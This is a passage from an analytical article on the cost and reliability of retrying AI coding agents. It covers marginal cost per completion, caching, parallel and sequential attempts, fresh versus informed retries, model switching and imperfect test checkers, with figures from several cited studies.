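| 1 | 59.7% | $0.42 | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.61 | $0.92 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $0.77 | $1.13 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $0.93 | $1.32 | $10.14 |

Four attempts produce fixes at an average of $1.32 each, but the last few fixes cost $10.14 each, more than seven times as much. The $10.14 figure is also the least certain in the table. With four recorded runs, a fourth attempt can add a completion only on tasks where exactly one run succeeded, and the rise of 1.5 percentage points implies only about 30 such tasks. Huang gives no uncertainty interval for the figure.

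Two other sets of runs allow the same comparison between four attempts and one. The larger set covers 12 combinations of agent, model and settings, each with ten attempts at the same 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Its records contain no prices, so Huang counts every attempt as one unit of cost. The smaller set comes from τ²-bench, which tests agents that handle airline and telecom customers. It covers four configurations, with four attempts at each of 164 tasks.

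| Runs | Cost per completion, four attempts relative to one | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 coding configurations | 1.77 | 1.71 to 1.85 |
| τ²-bench, 4 configurations | 1.24 | 1.15 to 1.33 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 1.90 | 1.79 to 2.02 |

The first two ratios are medians across configurations. All three intervals lie above 1, but they account only for uncertainty due to which tasks each benchmark happened to include. The two coding sets use the same 500 tasks, so they are not separate confirmations. Huang also chose the data after they had been inspected, and describes the analysis as exploratory.

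### When to stop

Suppose each completion is worth V to the team. The expected net value per task under a cap of K is VQ(K) − B(K), and allowing attempt r adds to it as long as V is at least M_r. Under Huang's assumptions, the marginal cost M_r never falls as r increases, so if it exceeds V for one attempt, it does for all later ones. The team can therefore raise the cap one attempt at a time and stop before the first attempt whose M_r exceeds V. For the OpenHands runs, a team that values a fix at $5 should allow two attempts, and one that values it at $8 should allow three.

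The best cap can depend on tasks that the team has barely measured. In the running example with c = $1, a completion worth $6 justifies two attempts and one worth $9.50 justifies three. Above $10, the team should never stop, because even a hard task costs only $10 to complete. The beta distribution with the same s and ρ has α = β = 0.28. Its marginal cost is c(α + β + r − 1)/α, which rises by about $3.57 with every attempt, so the team should stop after six attempts if a completion is worth $20. The two collections are hard to tell apart from the first three attempts, because their marginal costs differ by only a few cents there.

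The rule can fail if a task's success rate changes between attempts. Suppose a team has 100 tasks, each attempt costs $1 and each completion is worth $4. The first attempts complete 50 tasks. A package server then goes down, and second attempts complete only 5 of the remaining 50, at $10 per completion. Once the server is back, third attempts complete 30 of the remaining 45, at $1.50 per completion. A team following the rule would stop after one attempt per task, with a net value of 50 × $4 − $100 = $100. Allowing two attempts would reduce this to $70, but allowing three would raise it to $145. When marginal costs can fall, the team has to calculate the net value for every cap on attempts and choose the highest. It also has to do this when an attempt adds no completions, because the marginal cost per completion is then undefined.

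Even when the rule works, it gives one cap for all tasks. A team that could tell hard tasks from easy ones beforehand would do better with a different cap for each.

### What goes into the cost of an attempt

Running a coding agent means paying for much more text than it writes, because at every step the software sends the model the whole session history, including opened files and test results. Bai and colleagues recorded eight models working on the SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that input tokens dominated the cost. In a closer study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the largest expense was rereading text the provider had already processed, even though those tokens were heavily discounted.

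Costs also vary between attempts at the same task. The most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a narrower spread, a factor of 1.34, for reruns of an identical specification. In that study, one test run costing eleven cents predicted spending on a new task with a typical error of 36%, even under different specifications and effort settings, compared with 161% without any run. A team considering a retry has already made one run, so it can estimate the cost of the retry reasonably well.

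Harder tasks tend to cost more per attempt, which adds to the cost of retrying them. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all eight failed than on the 230 that all eight solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi-K2. The researchers suggest that models have no reliable way to recognise an unsolvable task, so they keep searching and rereading files.

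In Huang's OpenHands data, a first attempt cost $0.42 on average, while later attempts, made only on tasks that had already failed, cost about $0.48. If all attempts had cost the same, the cost per completion would have risen by 75% between one attempt and four, instead of the actual 90%. Most of the increase therefore comes from repeated failure on the same tasks, and the rest from those tasks being more expensive. Cost differences between failed and successful runs of the same task hardly mattered, since the ratio changed by less than half a percent when Huang gave every run its task's average cost.

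#### Cached prompts

Prompt caching makes a retry cheaper than the first attempt. The provider stores its processed version of a prompt and charges less when a later request begins with the same text. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, storing text costs 1.25 times the normal input price for five minutes and twice that price for an hour. Reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price on most Claude models and a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens, $12.50 per million tokens written to the cache and $1 per million tokens read from it.

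If all 200,000 input tokens in the earlier example of a $1.00 attempt with Claude Opus 5.5 belong to the prompt, the first attempt costs $1.20 with a five-minute cache, and a retry within those five minutes costs $0.24. Caching adds $0.20 to the first attempt and saves $0.76 on a second, so it lowers the expected cost when more than about 26% of first attempts fail. If the tests take longer than five minutes, the cache may expire before the retry, and the team would need the more expensive one-hour cache.

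With these prices, attempts no longer all cost the same. In the running example, the marginal costs per completion become $2.40, $1.33, $2.19 and $2.37, so the second attempt gives better value than the first. Agents benefit less than this calculation suggests, because two fresh sessions share only the instructions and the bug report. After that, each session opens different files and writes different code, so neither can reuse the other's cached text.

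#### Checking and waiting

Running the tests is usually cheap by comparison. OpenAI charges $0.12 for 20 minutes in a container (an isolated environment for running code) with 4 GB of memory, so a ten-minute test run costs about $0.06. Anthropic charges $0.05 per hour after the first 1,550 hours each month. Human inspection can cost more than generation, as Chan and Allen's image-editing figures show. If a person has to check every output, c should include this cost.

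Teams can also pay less by waiting longer. Both providers halve their token prices for batch processing, in which a customer submits many requests together and collects the results later. According to OpenAI's *Batch API*, results arrive within 24 hours, and often sooner. Both companies also offer a faster service at twice the standard price on their newest models. The wait matters more for retries than for single attempts, because four attempts in sequence may require four batches and take up to four days.

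### Attempts in parallel and in sequence

A team can save time by starting all K attempts at once. The share of tasks completed is still Q(K), because fresh retries don't use the results of earlier attempts. But the team pays Kc for every task, including those that succeed on the first attempt, whereas in a sequential loop it pays only for attempts up to the first success. As a compromise, the team can make one attempt and, if it fails, start the rest together.

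In the running example with a cap of four, all three policies complete 67.2% of tasks. The table gives waiting time in rounds, where a round is the time needed for one attempt and its check.

| Policy | Spending per task | Cost per completion | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2.28c | 3.39c | 2.28 rounds | 4 rounds |
| One, then three together | 2.50c | 3.72c | 1.5 rounds | 2 rounds |
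| Four together | 4.00c | 5.95c | 1 round | 1 round |

The middle policy costs only 10% more than the sequential one and halves the longest wait. The extra cost is small because the first attempt succeeds on most of the easy tasks, and the sequential policy would probably have used all the remaining attempts on the tasks where it fails. The first attempt can also write the prompt to the cache for the other three to read. Starting all four attempts together costs 1.73c more than the sequential policy and saves 1.28 rounds of waiting on average, so it is worthwhile only if saving a round is worth at least 1.35c to the team.

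Correlated failures make parallel attempts less wasteful relative to sequential ones. In the mixed collection, four parallel attempts cost 1.76 times as much as a sequential loop with the same cap, but they would cost 2.13 times as much if every task had a success rate of 0.5. Stopping early saves less on tasks that fail repeatedly because they need most of their attempts under either policy.

Batch discounts can make parallel attempts cheaper than a sequential loop. Four parallel attempts at half price cost 2c per task, compared with 2.28c for a sequential loop at full price. This works for tasks that need a single request, such as writing one function. An agent must see the result of each step before taking the next, and Anthropic offers no batch discount for its managed agent sessions.

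The figures for parallel attempts also assume that every attempt runs to the end. If the software cancels the remaining attempts as soon as one passes, as in *h1*, the team avoids part of the extra cost. The saving depends on whether successful attempts finish earlier than failed ones.

### Moving on to another task

*More Bang for the Buck* proposes Reset-and-Discard, a method for ordering attempts across tasks. A team makes one attempt at each task in a queue. Tasks that succeed leave the queue, and tasks that fail go to the back for another attempt in the next round. The paper compares this with solving to completion, in which the team retries one task until it succeeds and only then starts the next.

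The mathematical argument uses renewal theory, the study of processes that start afresh after each event. A team solving to completion starts afresh each time it finishes a task and draws a new one at random. If a task takes T = E[1/p] attempts on average (5.56 in the running example), the team completes about t/T tasks in t attempts over the long run. When the success rates have a power-law exponent α below 1, T is infinite and the number of completions grows only as t^α. With α = 0.34, doubling the attempts yields only about 27% more completions.

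Suppose the team can leave a task after τ failed attempts and take a new one from an unlimited supply. The average number of attempts per completion is then the expected number of attempts per task under a cap of τ, divided by the share of tasks that succeed within the cap. This is the same ratio as Huang's cost per completion, with τ as the cap and c = 1. For the running example, it is 2.00, 2.54, 3.01 and 3.39 for τ from one to four. The paper proves that the ratio never falls as τ increases, whatever the distribution of success rates, so it is best to move on after every failure, which takes an average of 1/E[p] attempts per completion. The team's budget of two attempts per bug would have been right if it could always switch to a new bug after a failed attempt.

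With a finite list, the advantage lasts until the easy tasks run out. Suppose the team in the opening example has only $1,000 for its 1,000 bugs. Trying each bug once fixes about 500, while retrying each bug until it is fixed before starting the next fixes about 180. With $1,500, the numbers are 590 and 270. If the team insists on fixing all 1,000, both methods cost about $5,556, because the order of the attempts doesn't change how many each bug needs.

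The researchers recorded the results of many attempts per problem, then simulated both methods on shuffled copies of those results. The table shows the share of problems Llama-3.1-8B solved when the total number of attempts equalled the number of problems.

| Problems | Solving to completion | Reset-and-Discard |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, 164 programming problems | 9.3% | 63.7% |
| GSM8K, 1,319 mathematics problems | 33.6% | 81.3% |
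| MMLU-Pro, 500 multiple-choice questions | 10.4% | 46.5% |

The savings were largest on SWE-bench Lite, where the researchers reused the 250 samples per issue that Brown and colleagues had released. Solving 10% of 266 issues took 182 attempts with Reset-and-Discard and 6,448 with solving to completion. For targets between 5% and 25%, Reset-and-Discard needed 17 to 36 times fewer attempts and cost 18 to 38 times less. The savings were smaller with gpt-oss-20b, a newer reasoning model, at its default effort. There, Reset-and-Discard needed about 2.4 times fewer attempts on HumanEval and 4 times fewer on MMLU-Pro.

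Few teams would spend hundreds of attempts on one bug while others wait, so these ratios overstate the benefit for anyone who already uses a low cap. The paper's tests with larger values of τ are a better guide. On HumanEval with a budget of five attempts per problem, Llama-3.1-8B solved 88.2% with τ = 1, 87.3% with τ = 2 and 83.6% with τ = 4. With a budget of one attempt per problem, the rates were 63.9%, 36.4% and 19.8%. The order of attempts thus matters most when the budget is too small to reach every task.

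Switching tasks can lose the cache discount, because a stored prompt may expire before its task comes up again. To test the effect, the researchers estimated computing time on GSM8K, assuming that Reset-and-Discard processed every prompt from scratch while solving to completion processed each problem's prompt only once. With a budget that let solving to completion reach 50.0% of the problems, Reset-and-Discard still reached 95.6%.

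All of these gains depend on one completed task being as good as another. That is a reasonable assumption for a company paid per solved problem, or for a laboratory gathering correct solutions as training data. It doesn't hold for a team whose payment system is down because of one bug. Fixing ten other bugs won't bring the system back, and moving the urgent bug to the back of the queue only delays its next attempt. If each attempt has a 0.1 chance of success, the fix will take ten attempts on average. If the team doesn't know the success rate p, the expected number is E[1/p], with the expectation taken over the values p might have.

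## Retries that see the failed attempt, and changes of prompt or model

The cost calculations so far assume fresh retries, but many tools keep the failed attempt. For example, when a patch fails its tests, the software adds the patch and the error message to the conversation and asks the model for a correction. The second attempt in such an informed retry has its own success rate, which may be higher than the first because the model can see what went wrong, or lower because it copies from a wrong answer.

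A drop in the success rate after a failure doesn't show that seeing the failed output hurt the retry. In the running example, first attempts succeed 50% of the time, and fresh retries after one failure succeed 18% of the time, because most of the remaining tasks are hard. If informed retries succeeded 30% of the time, the feedback would have helped, even though 30% is below 50%.

### Yang's two-rate model

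Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models an attempt as a chain of T steps that must all succeed. With nothing failed in the context, each step goes wrong with probability ε₀, so the attempt succeeds with probability p0 = (1 − ε₀)^T. After a failure, the error rate per step rises to ε₁, and every later attempt succeeds with probability p1 = (1 − ε₁)^T. All K attempts fail if the first one does and the other K − 1 do too, so the chance of success within K attempts is

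1 − (1 − p0)(1 − p1)^(K − 1).

If p1 = p0, this is the independence formula. The expression would also work if feedback helped and p1 were above p0, but Yang assumes p1 is lower. The paper's advice to clear the context before every retry follows from that assumption.

Yang applies the model to Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with one attempt and 81.2% within three. Independence predicts 1 − 0.239³, or 98.6%. Yang attributes the gap of 17.4 points to contamination by failed attempts and finds p1 from

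0.812 = 1 − 0.239 × (1 − p1)²,

which gives p1 = 0.113. With eight steps per attempt, the error rate per step would rise sevenfold, from 3.4% to 23.9%.

The paper reports that the model fits the data with an error below 0.001, but Yang chose p1, the only unknown, to reproduce the 81.2%. The model could have fitted any figure from 76.1% to 100% equally well.

A spread of task difficulty explains the same numbers without any contamination. Suppose the agent always solves 73% of the tasks and has a success rate of 0.113 on the other 27%, and every retry is fresh. First attempts then succeed 76.1% of the time. After K attempts, the unsolved share is 0.27 × 0.887^K, which equals 0.239 × 0.887^(K − 1) apart from rounding. Both explanations predict the same success rate for every K, so results for five or ten attempts could not distinguish them either. The same construction works whenever p1 is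 below p0, with a share (1 − p0)/(1 − p1) of the tasks having a success rate of p1 and the rest a rate of 1.

Less extreme mixtures also match the two published figures. If 19% of the tasks are impossible for the agent and the rest have a success rate of 0.937, fresh attempts solve 76% of tasks on the first try and 81% within three. The failure correlation ρ is then about 0.74, within the range that Mustahsan and colleagues measured for recent models.

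Yang's data on other coding agents also support this. USEagent solved 33.2% of tasks with one attempt and 49.5% within five fresh attempts, while independence predicts 86.7% within five. OpenHands solved 44.1% within five, against a predicted 79.0%. These gaps of 37 and 35 points are about twice Verdent's, although no failed attempt was in the context. Yang attributes them to correlated task difficulty and treats that as a separate problem, but Verdent's tasks differ in difficulty too. It also isn't clear that Verdent's later attempts had the earlier ones in context, because the description Yang quotes, "three consecutive attempts on the same issue", would also fit fresh retries.

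### Giving the same failed tasks both kinds of retry

An experiment can separate the two explanations. Researchers run one attempt on every task, collect the failures, and randomly assign each failed task to a fresh or an informed retry. Both groups have the same mix of difficulty, apart from chance, so any difference in recovery comes from what the model was shown. Trying both kinds of retry on every failed task is more precise, because it compares them on the same task. Both kinds of retry need the same cap, temperature and checker.

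Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran the paired version with three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 378 short Python problems. After a failed first attempt, each model got up to eight retries in each of four conditions. In the fresh condition, it saw only the original prompt. In the other three, it also saw its failed program, along with either a notice that the program was wrong, the test output, or the test output and an instruction to diagnose the fault in words before rewriting. The table shows the share of problems solved.

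| Model size (parameters) | First attempt | Fresh retries | Program and notice | Program and test output | Diagnosis added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

Fresh retries did best with the two smaller models, and the differences at 7 billion parameters could be due to chance. Retries with test output did not do measurably better than retries with the bare notice at any size. Retries with test output raised the smallest model's score by 12.2 points, which would have looked like a benefit of feedback if there had been no fresh retries for comparison.

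Verma attributes the harm from seeing a failed program to the model mostly editing that program. Between 33% and 68% of retries that saw the failed program were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh retries. Editing does less harm when the first program is nearly right. Across six model configurations, the harm shrank as first-attempt success rose, from 13.8 points for a model that solved 20% of problems on the first attempt to 1.9 points for one that solved 71%.

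*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested harder cases, using 290 combinations of task and model in which none of eight earlier samples had passed. With four new attempts in each condition, fresh retries solved 26 of them, and retries that saw only the failed code solved 8. Adding facts from the failed tests raised the second figure to 26, which offset the harm from showing the code but gave no advantage over fresh retries. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

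A retry can also include feedback without the failed output. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, had a 7-billion-parameter model write programs for a simulated robot arm and collected 252 initial failures. Up to five fresh retries with no added instruction recovered 68.3% of them. Recovery rose to 85.3% when the software added a short instruction matched to the type of failure, such as to lift the object after grasping it, but left out the failed program. When the software showed the model the failed program with the same kind of instruction and asked for an edit, recovery fell to 21.4%.

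The instructions didn't need to match the failure. Instructions drawn from other failures at the same task recovered 86.1%, and so did one fixed instruction per task. The gain therefore seems to come from better guidance about the task, which the team could have put in the original prompt.

### Evidence from larger models

These three experiments used mostly small models, and a stronger model may benefit more from an error message. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) gave seven models, up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, as many as four chances to correct a failed program after seeing it and the error message. Every model improved, by 5 to 17 percentage points on HumanEval and 16 to 30 on another set of Python problems. The models fixed about 77% of undefined-name errors, but only about 45% of errors where the program ran and gave a wrong result.

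Those gains are relative to not retrying. All the repairs ran at temperature zero, where a fresh retry would mostly return the same program, so the failed attempt was also the only source of variation. Arimbur concludes that repair becomes more advantageous than independent resampling as models become more capable. But useful resampling needs a higher temperature, so comparing it with repair changes both the temperature and the information given to the model.

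In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the harm directly by giving 11 models the same problems with and without a wrong draft solution in the prompt. They asked the models to check any draft before answering. The table shows accuracy on 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, with 16 answers per problem.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% |
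| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |

The strongest models lost little accuracy, and none on some other problem sets. Telling the models that the draft was wrong generally didn't restore their accuracy. The drafts came from a few selected models, so most models in the study were reading another model's mistake, with no test output to show where it was. The experiment therefore measures the effect of having a wrong answer in the context, without the benefit that real feedback might bring.

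Seeing earlier mistakes may lower accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. *Pigeonholing* (2026) measured accuracy on spatial reasoning problems with and without earlier mistakes in the conversation. The rank correlation between the two sets of accuracies was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 0.13 for GPT-4.1. For a model like GPT-4.1, accuracy on fresh attempts is a poor predictor of which tasks will succeed on retries that see the failed attempt.

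### Failed steps in an agent's history

An agent may recover from a failed step without restarting the whole attempt. The software usually records the failed tool call and its error message, then lets the model continue. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six small models (at most 1.7 billion parameters) by comparing the probabilities they gave to four candidate calls before and after such a record was added. The probability of the call that had just failed rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the rise occurred even when the record acknowledged the call without mentioning an error, so the main cause was the models' tendency to copy the text of the call.

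In Gumaan's test of a complete agent on 24 tasks, removing failed calls from the agent's context raised the share of failed actions that repeated an earlier failed action from 31% to 80%. The agent always chose the most probable token, so restoring the earlier context led it to make the same call again. A retry that doesn't see the failed attempt therefore needs some randomness to be worth running. Blocking the exact text of failed calls cut repetition to 8% but didn't increase the number of tasks the agent solved.

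Repeating a failed call may work if the server was temporarily unavailable, but a call refused for lack of permission will keep failing. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) found that after a temporary error, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call at most 37% of the time. The researchers then kept the failed call in the history and added a message restating the error and what to do next. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, this raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It had no measurable effect on a second benchmark. Deleting the failed call caused Llama models to stop instead of continuing with the task.

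Remembering failures helps most when there are few options and each can be ruled out. In a synthetic test in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026), a program that guessed at random but never repeated a failed option completed every task within the 56 errors allowed, while one that forgot its failures completed 79%. Memory helps less in writing a patch, because ruling out one wrong patch leaves countless others.

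Clearing the conversation also doesn't undo what the failed attempt did. If an agent has half-edited a file, a fresh retry has to restore the file too. Otherwise the model starts from a damaged file with no record of having caused the damage. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports that a clean history does harm in this situation.

Stopping an unpromising attempt early and starting over does not automatically help either. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) replayed recorded runs of coding agents and used a trained predictor to choose which ones to restart. With no limit on tokens, restarting the chosen runs solved almost the same share of tasks as restarting runs at random, because a new attempt faces the same task with the same success rate. Under a shared limit of 75,000 tokens, letting runs continue did better than restarting the chosen ones in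 all four settings.

### Raising the temperature

A higher temperature makes attempts more varied, but it also changes each task's success rate. Suppose every answer is a single token, with one right and one wrong option. In the running example, the right token is nine times as likely as the wrong one on easy tasks and one-ninth as likely on hard ones. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 takes the square root of these ratios, so the success rates become 0.75 and 0.25. First attempts still succeed half the time on average, but ρ falls from 0.64 to 0.25, and four attempts complete 84% of tasks instead of 67%. As the temperature approaches zero, the success rates approach 1 on easy tasks and 0 on hard ones, so ρ approaches 1 and the benefit of retrying disappears.

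Long outputs behave differently because a mistake at any point can ruin them. Suppose a program needs 100 correct tokens in a row and the model gives each one a probability of 0.99. The program is then correct 37% of the time. At a temperature of 2, attempts differ more from one another, but the probability per token falls to 0.91 and the program is correct only about 7 times in 100,000.

A team that can adjust the temperature should therefore compare settings by the share of tasks completed within its planned limit on attempts. A setting that lowers first-attempt success may still complete more tasks in four attempts if it raises the success rates on hard tasks enough. A wider variety of wrong answers does not in itself help a retry loop with a reliable checker.

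### Rewording the prompt

A new prompt can help if the old wording caused the failure. Suppose a team has two wordings of each request, and on every task one has a success rate of 0.9 and the other 0.1, but the team doesn't know which is better. If it picks one at random and uses it twice, it completes 59% of tasks, as in the running example. If it uses each wording once, both attempts fail with probability 0.1 × 0.9, so it completes 91%. The average success rate of an attempt is 0.5 either way, but the correlation between the two attempts changes from 0.64 to −0.64, because a failure with one wording now makes it more likely that the other is the better one.

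This is the most favourable case. If a task has a success rate of 0.1 under both wordings, switching between them does nothing.

Better guidance can raise the success rate itself. In a test on 700 new scenes, Aphale and Singh included their fixed instructions from the first attempt, and first-attempt success rose from 19.3% to 36.9%, although the new prompt also changed the general instruction for writing the program. This version solved 92.4% of scenes within six attempts, compared with 90.1% when the same instructions were added only after a failure. Choosing instructions to match each type of failure solved 89.6%, and the difference between that and 92.4% could be due to chance.

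Guidance can also make retries less successful when it doesn't suit the task. One instruction was to grasp objects at their centre, but a nut-fitting task required a grip on the rim. Retries with the instruction recovered 82.5% of failures on that task, while fresh retries without it recovered 97.5%.

### Switching to another model

A different model has its own success rate on every task, so switching can change both the average rate and the dependence between attempts. Let p_A and p_B be the rates of models A and B on a given task, with averages s_A and s_B. After A has failed once, the chance that B succeeds is

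E[(1 − p_A)p_B] / E[1 − p_A] = s_B − Cov(p_A, p_B)/(1 − s_A).

B is the better choice for the second attempt if its chance of success on a task that A has just failed is higher than A's own chance on a retry, s_A(1 − ρ). This can be true even if B's average success rate across all tasks is lower than A's.

Suppose A is the model in the running example. Model B has a success rate of 0.3 on the tasks that are easy for A and 0.4 on those that are hard for A. Model C resembles A but is slightly better on average, with rates of 0.98 and 0.08. Of the tasks A fails, 90% are hard for A, so B succeeds on them with probability 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.39.

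| Model for the second attempt | Its average success rate | Chance of success after A fails | Tasks completed in two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A again | 50% | 18% | 59% |
| B | 35% | 39% | 69.5% |
| C | 53% | 17% | 58.5% |

Although B is the weakest of the three models on average, it is by far the best second choice. Even if an attempt by B costs twice as much as one by A, each extra completion costs less.

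Iyengar proves a version of the condition for a budget of N attempts. Each task gets the weight w = (1 − p_A)^N, the probability that N attempts by A all fail. Giving some of those attempts to B raises completion if E[w log(1 − p_B)] is lower than E[w log(1 − p_A)]. The logarithms appear because the chance that several attempts all fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities. As N grows, the weights shift towards the tasks where A is weakest.

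Real models tend to fail on the same tasks. On 128 MATH problems, Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, and both models had success rates below 5% on the same 38 problems. If two models have the same average success rate and the same spread, and their rates have a correlation of 0.80, switching from one to the other after a failure removes only a fifth of the loss caused by correlated failures. With the running example's average and spread, switching would raise the chance of success after one failure from 18% to 24%, compared with 50% if the models' success rates were unrelated.

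The measured gain from mixing these two models was also small, at 1.6 percentage points over using one model. The predicted gain, assuming independent failures, was 5 points. Iyengar estimated correlations of 0.67 to 0.96 between pairs of models on MATH and CodeContests, after transforming the success rates to a normal scale.

These models date from 2024, but larger collections of agents show the same pattern. Iyengar examined the results of 175 systems on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found 67 tasks that were each solved by fewer than 5% of the systems, including 26 that none solved. Some of these tasks may have tests that reject valid fixes, in which case switching models wouldn't help. Ron and colleagues' programs, written by many different agents and models, also failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

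A team that switches models has to decide whether to show the second model the first one's failed output. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, wrong drafts from other models lowered accuracy, so passing on the failed attempt can lead the second model to the same mistake. Starting the second model from the original prompt avoids this, but the model then lacks any useful information from the error message.

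## When the checker passes the same mistake again

The calculations so far assumed a perfect checker, but real checkers miss mistakes. In one HumanEval task, a model must write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. Stroebl and colleagues show a solution that also truncates every number to an integer, so 2.5 becomes 2. The tests contain only whole numbers, so this solution passes, and any later attempt with the same mistake would pass too.

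### The chance of ending with a correct output

Two rates describe an imperfect checker on a given task. The true acceptance rate τ is the probability that it accepts a correct output, and the false acceptance rate f is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If the model's success rate is p, an attempt is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted whether or not it is correct with probability s = a + f(1 − p). Earlier formulas used τ and s for other quantities.

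The loop stops at the first output that passes. To end with a correct output on attempt r, the checker must reject r − 1 attempts, and the next one must be correct and pass. This has probability (1 − s)^(r−1) × a. Adding these probabilities for r from 1 to N gives

(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

Iyengar proves the same formula for a system that generates all N outputs first and then picks one at random from those that pass.

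The factor 1 − (1 − s)^N is the chance that at least one output passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The other factor, a/s, is the precision of acceptance, which doesn't depend on N. A hard task in the running example has p = 0.1. With a checker that has τ = 1 and f = 0.2, a = 0.1 and s = 0.28, so only 36% of the outputs that pass are correct. A perfect checker would allow 22 attempts to solve this task 90% of the time, but with this checker the chance levels off at 36%, because a wrong output usually passes before a correct one appears.

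Dividing through by a shows what sets this ceiling:

a/s = 1 / (1 + (f/τ) × (1 − p)/p).

If a model succeeds on a task once in a thousand attempts, even a checker that wrongly accepts only one bad output in a thousand will pass about as many wrong outputs as correct ones. Finding correct answers as rare as some in Brown and colleagues' samples requires a checker whose false acceptance rate is far below the model's success rate.

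The same checker loses few correct outputs when there are few attempts. Iyengar shows that the loss is at most N times the average of f(1 − p), compared with a checker that has the same τ and never accepts a wrong output. For f = 0.001 and five attempts, the loss is at most half a percentage point.

### Why a pass means less after earlier rejections

When a team doesn't know a task's success rate, a pass on the tenth attempt is less trustworthy than a pass on the first. Each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard, and a larger share of the passes on hard tasks are wrong. If the team already knows the success rate, the two passes are equally trustworthy.

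In the running example, again with τ = 1 and f = 0.2, easy tasks pass with probability 0.92 and hard tasks with probability 0.28. On the first attempt, 60% of all tasks pass and 50% pass with a correct output, so a pass is correct with probability 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. The checker rejects 8% of the easy tasks and 72% of the hard ones, which means that 90% of the tasks reaching a second attempt are hard. For these tasks,

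P(pass) = 0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 0.28 = 0.344

P(correct and pass) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

An output that passes on the second attempt is therefore correct with probability 0.18/0.344 = 0.52. By the third attempt, nearly 99% of the remaining tasks are hard, and the probability drops to 0.38.

| Attempt | Tasks that reach it | Correct output passes | Wrong output passes | Share of passes that are correct |
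|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50.0% | 10.0% | 83% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 7.2% | 6.6% | 52% |
| 3 | 26.2% | 2.9% | 4.7% | 38% |
| 4 | 18.7% | 1.9% | 3.4% | 36% |

The two middle columns are percentages of all tasks. Over four attempts, the team accepts correct outputs on 62.0% of tasks and wrong ones on 24.6%. With a perfect checker, it would accept correct outputs on 67.2% of tasks and no wrong ones.

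For a collection of tasks, the chance of ending with a correct output is the single-task formula averaged over the tasks. As the cap grows, this average approaches E[a/s], which here is the average of 0.98 and 0.36, or 0.67. Every task then ends with an accepted output, and a third of those outputs are wrong. With only one attempt per task, a sixth of the accepted outputs would have been wrong.

### Code that passes weak tests

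Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect on HumanEval in a study they later presented at ICLR 2026. They used the original HumanEval tests as the checker and counted a solution as correct only if it also passed HumanEval+, an extended version with many more tests for the same problems. If HumanEval+ also missed some mistakes, the true error rates would be higher than measured.

The researchers generated 200 solutions per problem and shuffled their order 1,000 times. For each cap on attempts, they took the first solution that passed the original tests. A correct solution earned a reward of 1, a wrong one received a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and a problem on which nothing passed earned 0. Computing carried no penalty, so the only possible reason to limit attempts was the risk that a wrong solution would pass.

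The researchers ran this experiment on four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to use the model at all. When it was low, the best limit varied a lot between models. With more attempts, the share of wrong solutions among those accepted rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but only slowly for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

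They also built a two-level model of difficulty that closely resembles the running example. For Llama 3.1 8B, they set the success rates at 0.87 on easy problems and 0.13 on hard ones, with 58% of problems easy and f = 0.25. If the harm from a wrong solution is 0.7 times the benefit of a correct one, the best cap is three attempts. The best cap falls to two when the harm equals the benefit, and to one when the harm is twice the benefit.

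A wider comparison included GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Phi-3, Cohere's Command models and older models such as Vicuna 7B and CodeGen. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong solutions among those that passed the original tests. For some weaker models, the solutions that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o. More attempts can't close this gap, because they don't raise the share of passing solutions that are correct. The wrong solutions that passed also followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less well than correct ones.

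#### What later studies found

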